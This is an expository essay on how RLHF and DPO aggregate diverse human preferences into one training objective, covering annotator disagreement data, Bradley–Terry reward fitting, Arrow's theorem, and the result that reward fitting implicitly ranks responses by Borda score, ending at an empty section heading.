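# Aggregating human preferences into AI objectives: fairness, economic efficiency and social choice theory

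## From many people's preferences to one training objective

Preference aggregation in AI is the problem of turning many people's judgments into a single objective for training a system. It arises because companies adjust language models, the systems behind chatbots, by asking people which responses they prefer, and people want different things. Two older fields address similar problems. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. Welfare economics is the study of when one outcome is better than another for a group whose members' interests conflict.

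Many of the disagreements are mundane. Annotators, the people developers recruit to compare responses, split over two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discusses style and other factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Annotators also split over a request for concepts for a video game about overthrowing the US government, where one response refuses and the other complies enthusiastically. Both examples come from *Diverging Preferences* (2024) by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, which examines the individual labels in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and 39 per cent of the pairs showed a real split, which excludes pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators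 for each, 24 per cent showed a real split. HelpSteer2's original public release left out the samples with high disagreement.

Most of this disagreement doesn't seem to come from carelessness. When the researchers examined small samples of the splits by hand, they named length as a cause in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases, against 14 and 24 per cent for errors in the responses. A preference for short answers isn't a mistake, so more careful labelling wouldn't remove it. The shares are rough because the samples were small and judged by hand, and one split can have several causes.

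A single model can't satisfy both camps. Its policy, the probability distribution over its responses to a given prompt, can favour the long answer, favour the short one or mix the two, but in each case some users get less of what they wanted. Letting the model adapt to each user may be enough for the necklace question. It helps less with the video game, since someone who thinks the model should refuse probably thinks it should refuse everyone. One person also provides too little feedback to train a separate model, so personalisation methods still pool information across users, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

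### How RLHF gets from comparisons to a policy

The best-known way to train a policy from human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, which had been trained to predict internet text. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses and to judge the model's responses. Training on the written examples produced a starting model, which serves as the reference policy. The rest of the method has three steps.

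Annotators first compare two or more responses to a prompt and say which they prefer. If they rank several responses, developers often break the ranking into pairs.

Then a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every response a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(y) for the score of response y to some prompt. The chance that an annotator prefers y to z is then

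P(y preferred to z) = exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))]

The predicted probability that y beats z depends only on the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0, y wins 50 per cent of the time, with a gap of 1 it wins 73 per cent, and with a gap of 2 it wins 88 per cent. Developers fit the reward model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In papers that apply the formula to one person, the gap is often β(u(y) − u(z)), where u is the person's utility (a number for how good a response is for them) and β is their choice sharpness. As β rises from near zero to very large values, the person goes from picking almost at random to nearly always picking the response that is better for them.

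Suppose that annotators compare just two responses and 60 per cent of the labels favour the first. The best-fitting gap between the responses' scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every annotator picks the first response 60 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent of annotators always pick the first and the other 40 per cent always pick the second. The standard interpretation is the former, which treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If the disagreements are real, fitting the scores is more than estimation. As Halpern and colleagues argue, the reward model is then a way of combining preferences, though nobody chose it for that purpose.

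On paper, an evenly split pair should at least get a small gap. Zhang and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They trained reward models and tested them on 500 fresh examples from each dataset, and the score gaps on pairs that divided annotators looked much like the gaps on pairs where annotators agreed. This held even when they trained on every individual label instead of the majority's verdict, which is the common practice. A large public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave its favoured response an average 76 per cent chance of winning on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. (The measure can't fall below 50 per cent, because it always looks at the model's own favourite. Still, 76 is a long way up.)

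In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its responses score well, while a penalty holds it near the reference policy. The training maximises

average r(y) over the policy's responses − λ × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero when the two are identical. The weight λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses β for this weight, which can be confused with choice sharpness. The penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

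This objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(r(y)/λ)

Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to the two responses from before, which have a gap of 0.41. At λ = 1, the trained policy produces the first response 60 per cent of the time, which happens to match the split among annotators. At λ = 0.1, it produces that response 98 per cent of the time, even though the labels are the same. The weight on the penalty therefore affects how often the 40 per cent of annotators who prefer the second response get it.

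Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the same formula so that a response's score equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its trained probability to its reference probability, plus a constant that all responses to the prompt share. The constant drops out because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores. Developers can then put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit them to the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training among the gains. But DPO keeps the same underlying objective and Bradley–Terry assumption, so it doesn't resolve how to combine the preferences of annotators who disagree.

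### Rankings, utilities and the 60/40 example

An annotator who picks one response over another reveals only an ordinal preference, meaning the order in which they rank the two. A cardinal preference also has a strength, which economists express with utilities. Suppose one person's utilities for three responses are 10, 9 and 0, and another's are 10, 1 and 0. Both people rank the responses in the same order, but replacing the best response with the second-best lowers the first person's utility by 1 and the second person's by 9.

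Comparisons are ordinal data: they record which response a person prefers, but not how strongly. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength from consistency, assigning a larger gap between y and z the more reliably y beats z. This makes some sense when one person answers many times. When the answers come from many people, y's win rate against z is the share of the population that prefers y, which need not reflect how strongly any of them prefers it.

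An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score, choice or lottery (a probability distribution over responses). Everyday voting rules are examples, and they can give very different results for the same preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three alternatives, here called X, Y and Z.

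| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

The Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place, and Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff removes the alternative with the fewest first places, which is Z, and transfers those ballots to their next choice; X then beats Y by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head contests, which here form a cycle: X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. The rule discards the narrowest win, X's over Y, so Y comes first. Each alternative wins under one of the three rules, all of them reasonable.

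An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative is better for someone without being worse for anyone else. A rule respects unanimity if it ranks one response above another whenever everyone prefers it. A majority preference for one response over another means that more than half of the people prefer it. A Condorcet winner is a response that has a majority preference over every other response. The circle among X, Y and Z shows that a Condorcet winner need not exist.

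It does exist in a simpler case, the 60/40 example, in which 100 users face three responses. Sixty of them rank A over B over C, and the other forty rank B over C over A. The win rates are:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – |

A is the Condorcet winner. C can be ruled out for most purposes because everyone prefers B to it. Some reasonable rules choose A and others choose B, because A is the favourite of 60 people but the last choice of 40, while B is nobody's last choice.

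No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this table. B always beats C, so B's score must be far above C's. A beats B more often than not, so A's score must be above B's. Those scores would imply that A almost always beats C, but A beats C only 60 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on these users' preferences must therefore get some of their win rates wrong. Which ones it gets wrong depends on the fitting procedure, which under idealised conditions works like the Borda count.

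### Fairness, economic efficiency and statistical efficiency

People who call a training objective "fair" or "efficient" can mean quite different things, and it's easy to slide from one to another.

Fairness covers at least two ideas, equal treatment and the protection of minorities. Voting theorists call the formal version of equal treatment anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues note that even this is open to question in AI development, where a developer might want to give experienced evaluators more weight. Equal treatment also doesn't ensure that minorities are protected. If the 60/40 split recurs on a thousand prompts, with the same 40 people in the minority, a model that always follows the majority will give those 40 people their last choice every time, even though every ballot counts equally.

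Economic efficiency means that no welfare is wasted. Its weak form, Pareto efficiency, rules out C in the example because B is better for everyone, but it doesn't decide between A and B. A stronger form maximizes total utility, which depends on how strongly people feel. B produces more welfare if the 60 only slightly prefer A and the 40 strongly dislike it, and A does if the reverse is true, even though the rankings are the same in both cases.

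A method is statistically efficient if it needs few labels to reach a given accuracy. With 100 randomly drawn comparisons of A and B, an estimate of A's win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it's about half a point. A more basic question is identification, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes as whether the data can distinguish the true model from rivals that would look the same. Even ten million labels, enough to estimate A's win rate very precisely, don't show how much the 40 mind getting A.

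A method can meet one of these standards and fail another. Picking one user at random and copying that person's ranking needs very few labels and is Pareto efficient, because it never picks C, but once the user is picked it ignores the other 99. Choosing one of the three responses at random with equal probability needs no labels and treats every user alike, but a third of the time it gives everyone C when they would all prefer B.

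### How the question reached AI

Social choice theory is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century. Later contributors include Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) in the 19th century and Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black in the 20th. Condorcet studied one method, majority voting, while Arrow studied aggregation rules in general. In 1951, Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more alternatives can meet a short list of attractive conditions at once.

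Around 2016, some machine ethics researchers began to see these tools as a way to handle cases where a machine may have to act even though philosophers don't agree on the right principles. Position papers by Greene and colleagues in 2016 and by Conitzer and colleagues in 2017 suggested combining many people's moral views, partly in the hope that individual mistakes would cancel out. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, then built such a system for self-driving cars that can't avoid a crash. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, who had chosen between accidents with different victims. The method learns a model of each voter's preferences, merges these into one summary model and holds a simulated vote when a dilemma comes up. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making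 in Automated Systems* (2022) later took up the same scheme.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, for the kind of summary model they used, the choice of voting rule hardly matters, because any rule that treats voters and alternatives symmetrically and never counts added support against an alternative will accept the same winner. They present this as a convenience for computation, which it is, but it also suggests that the contentious step was merging the preferences before the vote. In a parallel project, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare types of kidney patient and turned the answers into priority weights for breaking ties. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people favour a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. Anyone who reads a reward model's scores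 as welfare could make the same mistake of treating how often people choose something as a measure of how much it is worth.

RLHF then spread without any explicit vote to combine people's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" more broadly. After a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, Conitzer and colleagues argued for using social choice theory. They asked who should judge the outputs, in what format and by what criteria, and how developers should combine the judgments. One of their proposals is to have each member of a jury rank the same responses, then combine the rankings by an openly stated rule before training the reward model.

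By 2026 there were enough results for Halpern and colleagues to write a survey. It focuses less on arguing that the field should look at voting theory than on reporting what researchers found when they did, including which voting rule standard training implicitly applies and where that rule fails. The survey also identifies two differences from an election. A language model has practically endless possible responses rather than a fixed list of candidates, so a reward model has to generalize from a few people's judgments of a few responses to everything else. Users also interact only with the policy trained from the reward model, and that policy can fail to combine preferences well even when the reward model does.

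## Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Three users and three responses are enough to make majority voting break down. Suppose the users rank the responses like this:

| User | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z |
| 2 | Y, Z, X |
| 3 | Z, X, Y |

X beats Y because users 1 and 3 prefer it, Y beats Z because users 1 and 2 do, and Z beats X because users 2 and 3 do. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after Condorcet's account of it in 1785. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each user's ranking is consistent. If the group votes on two of the responses and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

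A reward model can't represent a cycle of preferences, because its scores are numbers, which have an order. With these three users and equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are all equal.

Majority voting is only one rule. Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better.

### The theorem and its proof

In Arrow's framework, a finite group of people each rank a fixed set of alternatives, with ties allowed. Their rankings together make up a preference profile, and an aggregation rule turns each profile into a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on the rule:

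- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile. Three people can rank three responses in 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 ways, counting ties, and the rule has to handle them all.
- Collective ordering: the collective ranking is always complete, so it compares every pair, and transitive, so if x is at least as high as y and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.
- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
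- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y. If everyone ranks that pair the same way in two profiles, the rule must rank it the same way in both.
- No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows on every pair and in every profile.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five when there are three or more alternatives.

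Familiar voting rules fail different conditions of the theorem. Majority voting looks at each pair separately, so it satisfies independence, but the cycle shows that it doesn't always produce an ordering. The Borda count always produces an ordering but violates independence. In the 60/40 example, B beats A by 140 points to 120. If the 40 users who rank B over C over A switch to B over A over C, A wins by 160 points to 140, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

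A standard proof of the theorem uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive if, for every pair of options x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, whatever anyone else prefers. Unanimity makes the whole population decisive, and a dictator is a decisive group of one. The proof shows that any decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating this step leads from the whole population to a dictator.

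The proof starts by showing that a group that can decide one pair of alternatives can decide every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x and everyone else prefers y. Take any third alternative z, and a profile in which the group ranks x over y over z while everyone else puts y above both x and z. The collective ranking has x above y by assumption and y above z by unanimity, so transitivity puts x above z. Since people outside the group can rank x and z in either order, independence extends this result to every profile in which the group prefers x to z. A similar argument shows that the group can also decide z over y, and repeating these steps covers every pair.

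Next, take a decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, G and H. Because the domain is unrestricted, the rule must handle a profile that arranges people in a Condorcet cycle:

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| G | x, y, z |
| H | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

G and H together are decisive and both prefer y to z, so the collective ranking puts y above z. Because the ranking is complete, it must also compare x with z. If it puts x above z, it agrees with G against everyone else, so G is decisive by the spreading argument. If it puts z level with x or higher, transitivity puts y above x. Only H prefers y to x, so H is likewise decisive. In either case, a smaller group is decisive. Because the population is finite, repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person, who is a dictator.

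### Does the theorem rule out alignment by RLHF?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to RLHF and drew a strong conclusion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each annotator has a complete and transitive ranking of the model's outputs.
2. RLHF has to combine these rankings by some voting rule.
3. A reasonable rule satisfies unanimity, independence and transitivity, and has no dictator.
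4. By Arrow's theorem, no such rule exists, so there is no unique voting rule for aligning a model democratically.
5. Users also have private preferences that others shouldn't override, and a related theorem by Sen shows that no rule can always protect these for even two people while respecting unanimity.
6. Universal alignment through RLHF is therefore impossible, and developers should align models narrowly, to particular groups of users.

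Voting rules disagree in Mishra's example, as they did in the earlier one with 23 voters. In his population, 30 per cent share user 1's ranking above, 45 per cent share user 2's and 25 per cent share user 3's. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, therefore picks Y, while instant runoff picks X.

Treating RLHF as a kind of vote is reasonable, and assuming that annotators have consistent rankings only makes aggregation easier. The weak point in Mishra's argument is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which he lists among the conditions that any reasonable rule should satisfy but does not defend separately. Elsewhere he describes the democratic norm as treating every annotator equally, and the Borda count does that. It also meets Arrow's other conditions: it handles every profile of rankings, produces an ordering, respects unanimity and has no dictator. Arrow's theorem is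 therefore an obstacle to democratic training only if democracy requires independence.

Mishra's argument is even weaker when it concludes that any model trained by RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". Arrow and Sen proved that every rule fails for some possible profile. It doesn't follow that a rule fails for a developer's actual users, let alone for each of them. One response can't satisfy people who want different things, but that is clear without a theorem.

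Unlike Mishra, Conitzer and colleagues argue from Arrow's theorem that a rule based on rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes only by weakening independence, as many usable rules do. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against the naive reading that democracy with direct public input is untenable. They think the conditions a rule should meet depend on the decision it is used for.

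### How RLHF differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig also argue that classical results need adjusting before they apply to RLHF. Their comparison comes down to four differences:

| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list | Endless combinations of prompt and response, of which annotators see a sample |
| Input | Usually a full ranking from every voter | Noisy comparisons of a few pairs from each annotator, who may not be typical of users |
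| Output | One or more winners | A score for any response, including new ones |
| Evaluation | Formal conditions on the rule, or the welfare its winner produces | How well the scores carry over to unseen prompts and responses |

These differences matter, but they don't remove the impossibility, which already arises with three alternatives and so isn't avoided by having endlessly many. A few comparisons from each annotator also contain less information than the full rankings Arrow assumed, and if no rule can meet his conditions with full rankings, none can with less information. Noise in one person's answers can show how strongly that person feels, but it is much less informative once a developer pools one-off answers from many people.

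Using the structure of the alternatives looks more promising. Dai and Fleisig propose describing each response by a list of features and each person by the weight they give to each feature, so a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum. This rules out some profiles, but the cycle can still occur with only two features. If X scores 0 on both features, Y scores 1 on the first only, and Z scores 1 on the second only, then people with weights (−1, −2), (2, 1) and (−1, 1) have the rankings of users 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

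Sampling annotators creates a problem that Arrow's conditions don't cover. A rule can treat all annotators alike and still ignore users outside the sample. An annotator who labels more pairs also has more influence.

RLHF violates Arrow's independence condition. Its scores always produce a complete and transitive collective ranking, but training fits all the scores together, so comparisons with one response can affect the order of two others. In the 60/40 example, A scores higher than B if annotators compare only those two, but B scores higher if they compare all three pairs equally often, because B wins every comparison with C, which raises its score.

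Dai and Fleisig rewrite several voting conditions to cover responses that no annotator has seen. Under their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population values response a above response b by more than some margin, the reward model must score a above b by more than that margin too. The population includes people who were not asked for their preferences. Other conditions, such as a ban on ties, have no clear counterpart when the output is a set of scores.

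Their version of the Condorcet condition is less convincing. It requires A to outscore B when the population's average reward gap favours A by more than the margin. They describe this as capturing majority preference, but an average can go against the majority. If 60 users prefer A to B by 1 unit and 40 prefer B to A by 3, the average gap favours B by 0.6, even though most users prefer A. The condition is therefore a comparison of total welfare, which requires putting different people's rewards on one scale.

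A developer also has to decide what the alternatives are. They could be responses or, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out, whole models, each defined by the values of a very large number of parameters. People can't rank whole models directly, which is one reason classical results have been hard to apply.

### Restricting preferences or weakening independence

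One way around the theorem is to give up unrestricted domain. Suppose three users care only about the length of an answer. One wants it as short as possible, another as long as possible, and the third likes medium best and long second. Medium beats both short and long by 2 to 1, and long beats short by 2 to 1, so the majority ranking is medium, long, short, with no cycle.

Economists call these preferences single-peaked. The alternatives lie along a common line, and each person likes alternatives less the further they lie in either direction from that person's favourite point. In 1948 Black proved that if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, majority voting always gives an ordering, with the median person's favourite at the top. Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* that the rankings in a Condorcet cycle don't fit on any such line. They don't fit because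 every response in the cycle is somebody's last choice, and a response in the middle of a line can't be anyone's last choice.

The 60/40 example is single-peaked along the line A, B, C, and majority voting ranks the responses in that order. Restricting preferences to single-peaked ones removes cycles, but A still comes first even though 40 people rank it last.

It also depends on people disagreeing along one dimension. That may be realistic for length alone, but responses also differ in tone and willingness to refuse. Deliberation might help, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that it can bring preferences closer to single-peaked. A developer could also measure how often cycles occur in real users' preferences and accept a rule that rarely fails. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that worst-case results can rule out methods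 that work well on realistic data, but that methods tuned to such data can fail badly when conditions change or people game them.

Relaxing the requirement that the collective preference be an ordering helps less. Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be transitive but ties needn't be, the rules that meet Arrow's other conditions are all oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the collective ranking puts x strictly above y whenever every member of a fixed group does, and any member who prefers y to x can prevent that ranking. Including everyone in the group treats people equally, but then one objector among a million users can stop one response from being ranked above another.

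That leaves independence, and a good argument for it is that it stops a spoiler candidate from changing the result by splitting the vote. Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, illustrates this with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty per cent of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25 per cent rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35 per cent rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. Trump wins a plurality vote with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

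But Maskin argues that independence of irrelevant alternatives is stronger than it needs to be, because it also excludes evidence about how strongly people feel. An observer who knows only how one person ranks three alternatives should expect a bigger gap in utility between first and third than between first and second. If the three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, for example, the expected gaps are 0.5 and 0.25.

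His modified condition requires the collective ranking of x and y to stay the same between two profiles only if each person ranks x and y the same way in both *and* has the same number of alternatives between them. This still rules out plurality voting and the spoiler in his example. Maskin then proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies the modified condition along with unrestricted domain and four others:

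- anonymity, or equal treatment of people
- neutrality, or equal treatment of alternatives
- positive responsiveness: if x and y are tied and some people switch to preferring x, x comes out ahead
- ranking consistency: if separate groups each produce the same strict ranking, its top alternative also comes top when the groups combine

The proof assumes strict rankings and a continuum of voters, a population so large that each person is like a point on a line. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite populations by adding a condition that small changes in voters' preferences shouldn't affect the outcome too much.

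The theorem is a good argument for the Borda count, but only if one accepts all its conditions. Maskin describes a rule for three alternatives, devised by Gabriel Gendler, that differs from the Borda count and meets every condition except ranking consistency. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) weaken independence in another way, add five further conditions, and arrive at a different method.

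The inference about strength of feeling is also weak when a language model generates the alternatives. In the 60/40 example, 40 people place C between B and A, and under the Borda count this ranking counts as a strong preference for B over A. That is reasonable if C is an unrelated response. If C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, however, anyone who prefers B to A will probably prefer C to A as well, so C's position shows very little about strength. Yet adding C to a contest between A and B still changes the Borda winner from A to B.

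Conitzer and colleagues call B and C clones because nobody ranks A between them. They note that near-identical responses may be common for chatbots and that the Borda count handles clones badly. The order of A and B can also depend on where people rank C, which gives them a reason to misreport their preferences, though the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that almost every voting rule has some version of this problem.

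### Using utilities, grades or lotteries

Another way around Arrow's theorem is to collect more than rankings. If people's utilities are on a common scale, a developer can rank options by the sum of those utilities or by the utility of the worst-off person. Harsanyi's theorem supports using the sum on separate grounds. Both rules produce an ordering for every profile of utilities, respect unanimity and have no dictator. They also satisfy a version of independence in which the comparison of A and B depends only on everyone's utilities for A and B.

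Knowing the strength of each person's own preferences isn't enough. Suppose again that 60 users gain 1 unit each from A rather than B, and 40 lose 3 units each. B wins by 120 to 60. But if nothing fixes how one person's units compare with another's, we can multiply the first group's numbers by 10 without changing what they mean, and then A wins by 600 to 120. Sen proved that the impossibility remains when utilities measure strength but aren't comparable between people.

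Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless. Maskin's more practical worry is that an experimenter can check whether someone prefers x to y by offering both and seeing which they take, but has no similar test for how much they prefer it. People also have a reason to exaggerate their utilities even when there are only two alternatives. Reward scores don't solve this, since an ordinary reward model infers them from how often people choose each response.

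A less demanding option is to have annotators grade each response from "terrible" to "excellent", and then to rank the responses by their median grade. With an odd number of annotators, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once those are restated in terms of grades instead of rankings. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left out this possibility. But the grades need to mean roughly the same thing to every annotator. If one annotator's "good" is another's "acceptable" and nobody knows who is strict, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a closely related theorem applies.

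Arrow's theorem also concerns rules that produce rankings, and a language model doesn't have to rank its responses. Choosing a single winner doesn't avoid the problem, because a similar theorem covers that case, but a policy can choose among responses at random. For the three users in the cycle, it could produce X, Y and Z a third of the time each. Each response beats one of the others by majority and loses to the other by the same margin, so none beats the mixture on average. This mixture is an example of a maximal lottery. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that randomising could also be fairer on controversial questions, where always giving the same answer would leave out one side.

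With a lottery, two people who ask the same question can get different answers. That may be fine for a question about a necklace, but it is odd for a request that a model should perhaps refuse. The model would sometimes refuse and sometimes comply, and people on both sides might think that worse than a consistent rule. A lottery also doesn't by itself supply the scores that ordinary RLHF trains on, so developers need a different training objective. Rawat counts maximal lotteries among the methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit, but notes that some of this work is still at the preprint stage.

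For AI, Arrow's theorem establishes something narrower than Mishra claimed, though still important. Any method that turns people's rankings into an objective must give up at least one of the five conditions or change its inputs or outputs, and a developer should be able to explain why that choice suits the case. Reward models' usual practice isn't much of a reason to give up independence, especially when the responses include near-copies. Mishra also proposed that developers state their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model's training and limits. That proposal doesn't depend on his claim about universal alignment. If several defensible rules would produce different models from the same annotators' rankings, outsiders can't assess the result without knowing which rule the developer used.

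## The voting rule inside reward learning

Fitting the reward model in RLHF applies a voting rule, although the developer never picks one. If annotators supply unlimited comparisons and every response to a prompt can take any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the other responses in the comparison data. This is the Borda count on a different scale. In the 60/40 example, B's 140 points out of a possible 200 are a Borda score of 0.7.

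### Why the fit follows the Borda count

Start with one pair of responses, y and z. Suppose that a share p of the population prefers y. Write g for the score gap r(y) − r(z), and σ(g) for the Bradley–Terry model's predicted chance that y wins. Making the recorded choices as probable as possible is the same as minimising a loss, and with unlimited data the average loss on this pair is

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g)

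The derivative of this loss with respect to g is σ(g) − p, the predicted win rate minus the actual one. With only two responses, fitting the model makes the two win rates equal.

With more responses, the total loss adds up the losses on all the pairs. Moving r(y) changes y's gap with every other response at once, so at the minimum the errors for y only have to cancel out overall. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the first-order condition for each response y is

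sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of P(y preferred to z)

Dividing both sides by the number of other responses turns the left-hand side into the average win rate that the model predicts for y and the right-hand side into y's Borda score. The fitted model must therefore match each response's average win rate, though its predictions for individual pairs can be wrong.

It remains to show that a higher average means a higher score. Counting a comparison of y with itself as half a win adds ½ to both sides for every response, so the order doesn't change. The left-hand side is now f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when its reward r is higher.

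The proof assumes that a best fit exists with finite scores. No such fit exists if, say, there are two responses and one always wins, because widening the gap between their scores always improves the fit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which guarantees a single best fit. The penalty adds a term to the left-hand side that also rises with r(y), so the proof still works.

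According to Halpern and colleagues, in 1929 Ernst Zermelo found the equation that sets predicted averages equal to actual ones, in a paper on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952. All three assumed that a Bradley–Terry model generated the win rates. Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

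Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested it on synthetic data, with the numbers from 0 to 1 as the alternatives. Everyone valued numbers below 0.8 at face value. Half the population valued numbers above 0.8 at twice their face value, and the other half valued them at zero. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores. Numbers above 0.8 have the highest average utility, but their Borda scores are only about 0.45 to 0.55, compared with nearly 0.9 for a number just below 0.8.

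A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so it can't set each score freely. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward that is linear in fixed features can't implement the Borda count, and that such restrictions can even violate unanimity. The equivalence therefore describes the scores that would minimize the training loss if each could be set freely, which a real model may not reach.

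### The 60/40 example under standard training

In the 60/40 example, the Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B comes first even though most users prefer A to B.

Solving the first-order conditions gives reward scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. (Only the gaps matter, so A's score can be set at zero.) The predicted win rates are quite far from the real ones:

| Pair | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
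|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first has the wrong winner. Yet the predicted averages are still 60 per cent for A, 70 for B and 20 for C. No scores can match all three win rates, so the fit is a compromise that moves A below B.

In policy training, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/λ) and rescales, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a larger multiplier. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability, the trained policy at λ = 1 produces B 51 per cent of the time, A 38 per cent and C 11 per cent. At λ = 0.1 it produces B 95 per cent of the time. DPO gives the same result under these idealised conditions because it fits the same loss.

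Users may still rarely see a response that has a high Borda score. For example, the reference policy might produce A 90 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each. Training at λ = 1 then raises B's probability by more than a third, but only to 7 per cent, while A's rises to 92 per cent.

Without C, A would come first, so the fit violates Arrow's independence condition. The Borda score also shows how much of C it takes to put B ahead. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison from a pool in which C has share c. Against opponents A and B, A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's (0.5 and 0.6, against 0.4 and 0.5). Against C, B's win rate is 0.4 higher than A's. B therefore comes first when 0.4c is more than 0.1(1 − c), that is, when c is more than a fifth. C's share depends on which responses a model happened to generate for annotators to compare, not on anyone's opinion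 of A or B.

### Near-duplicate responses

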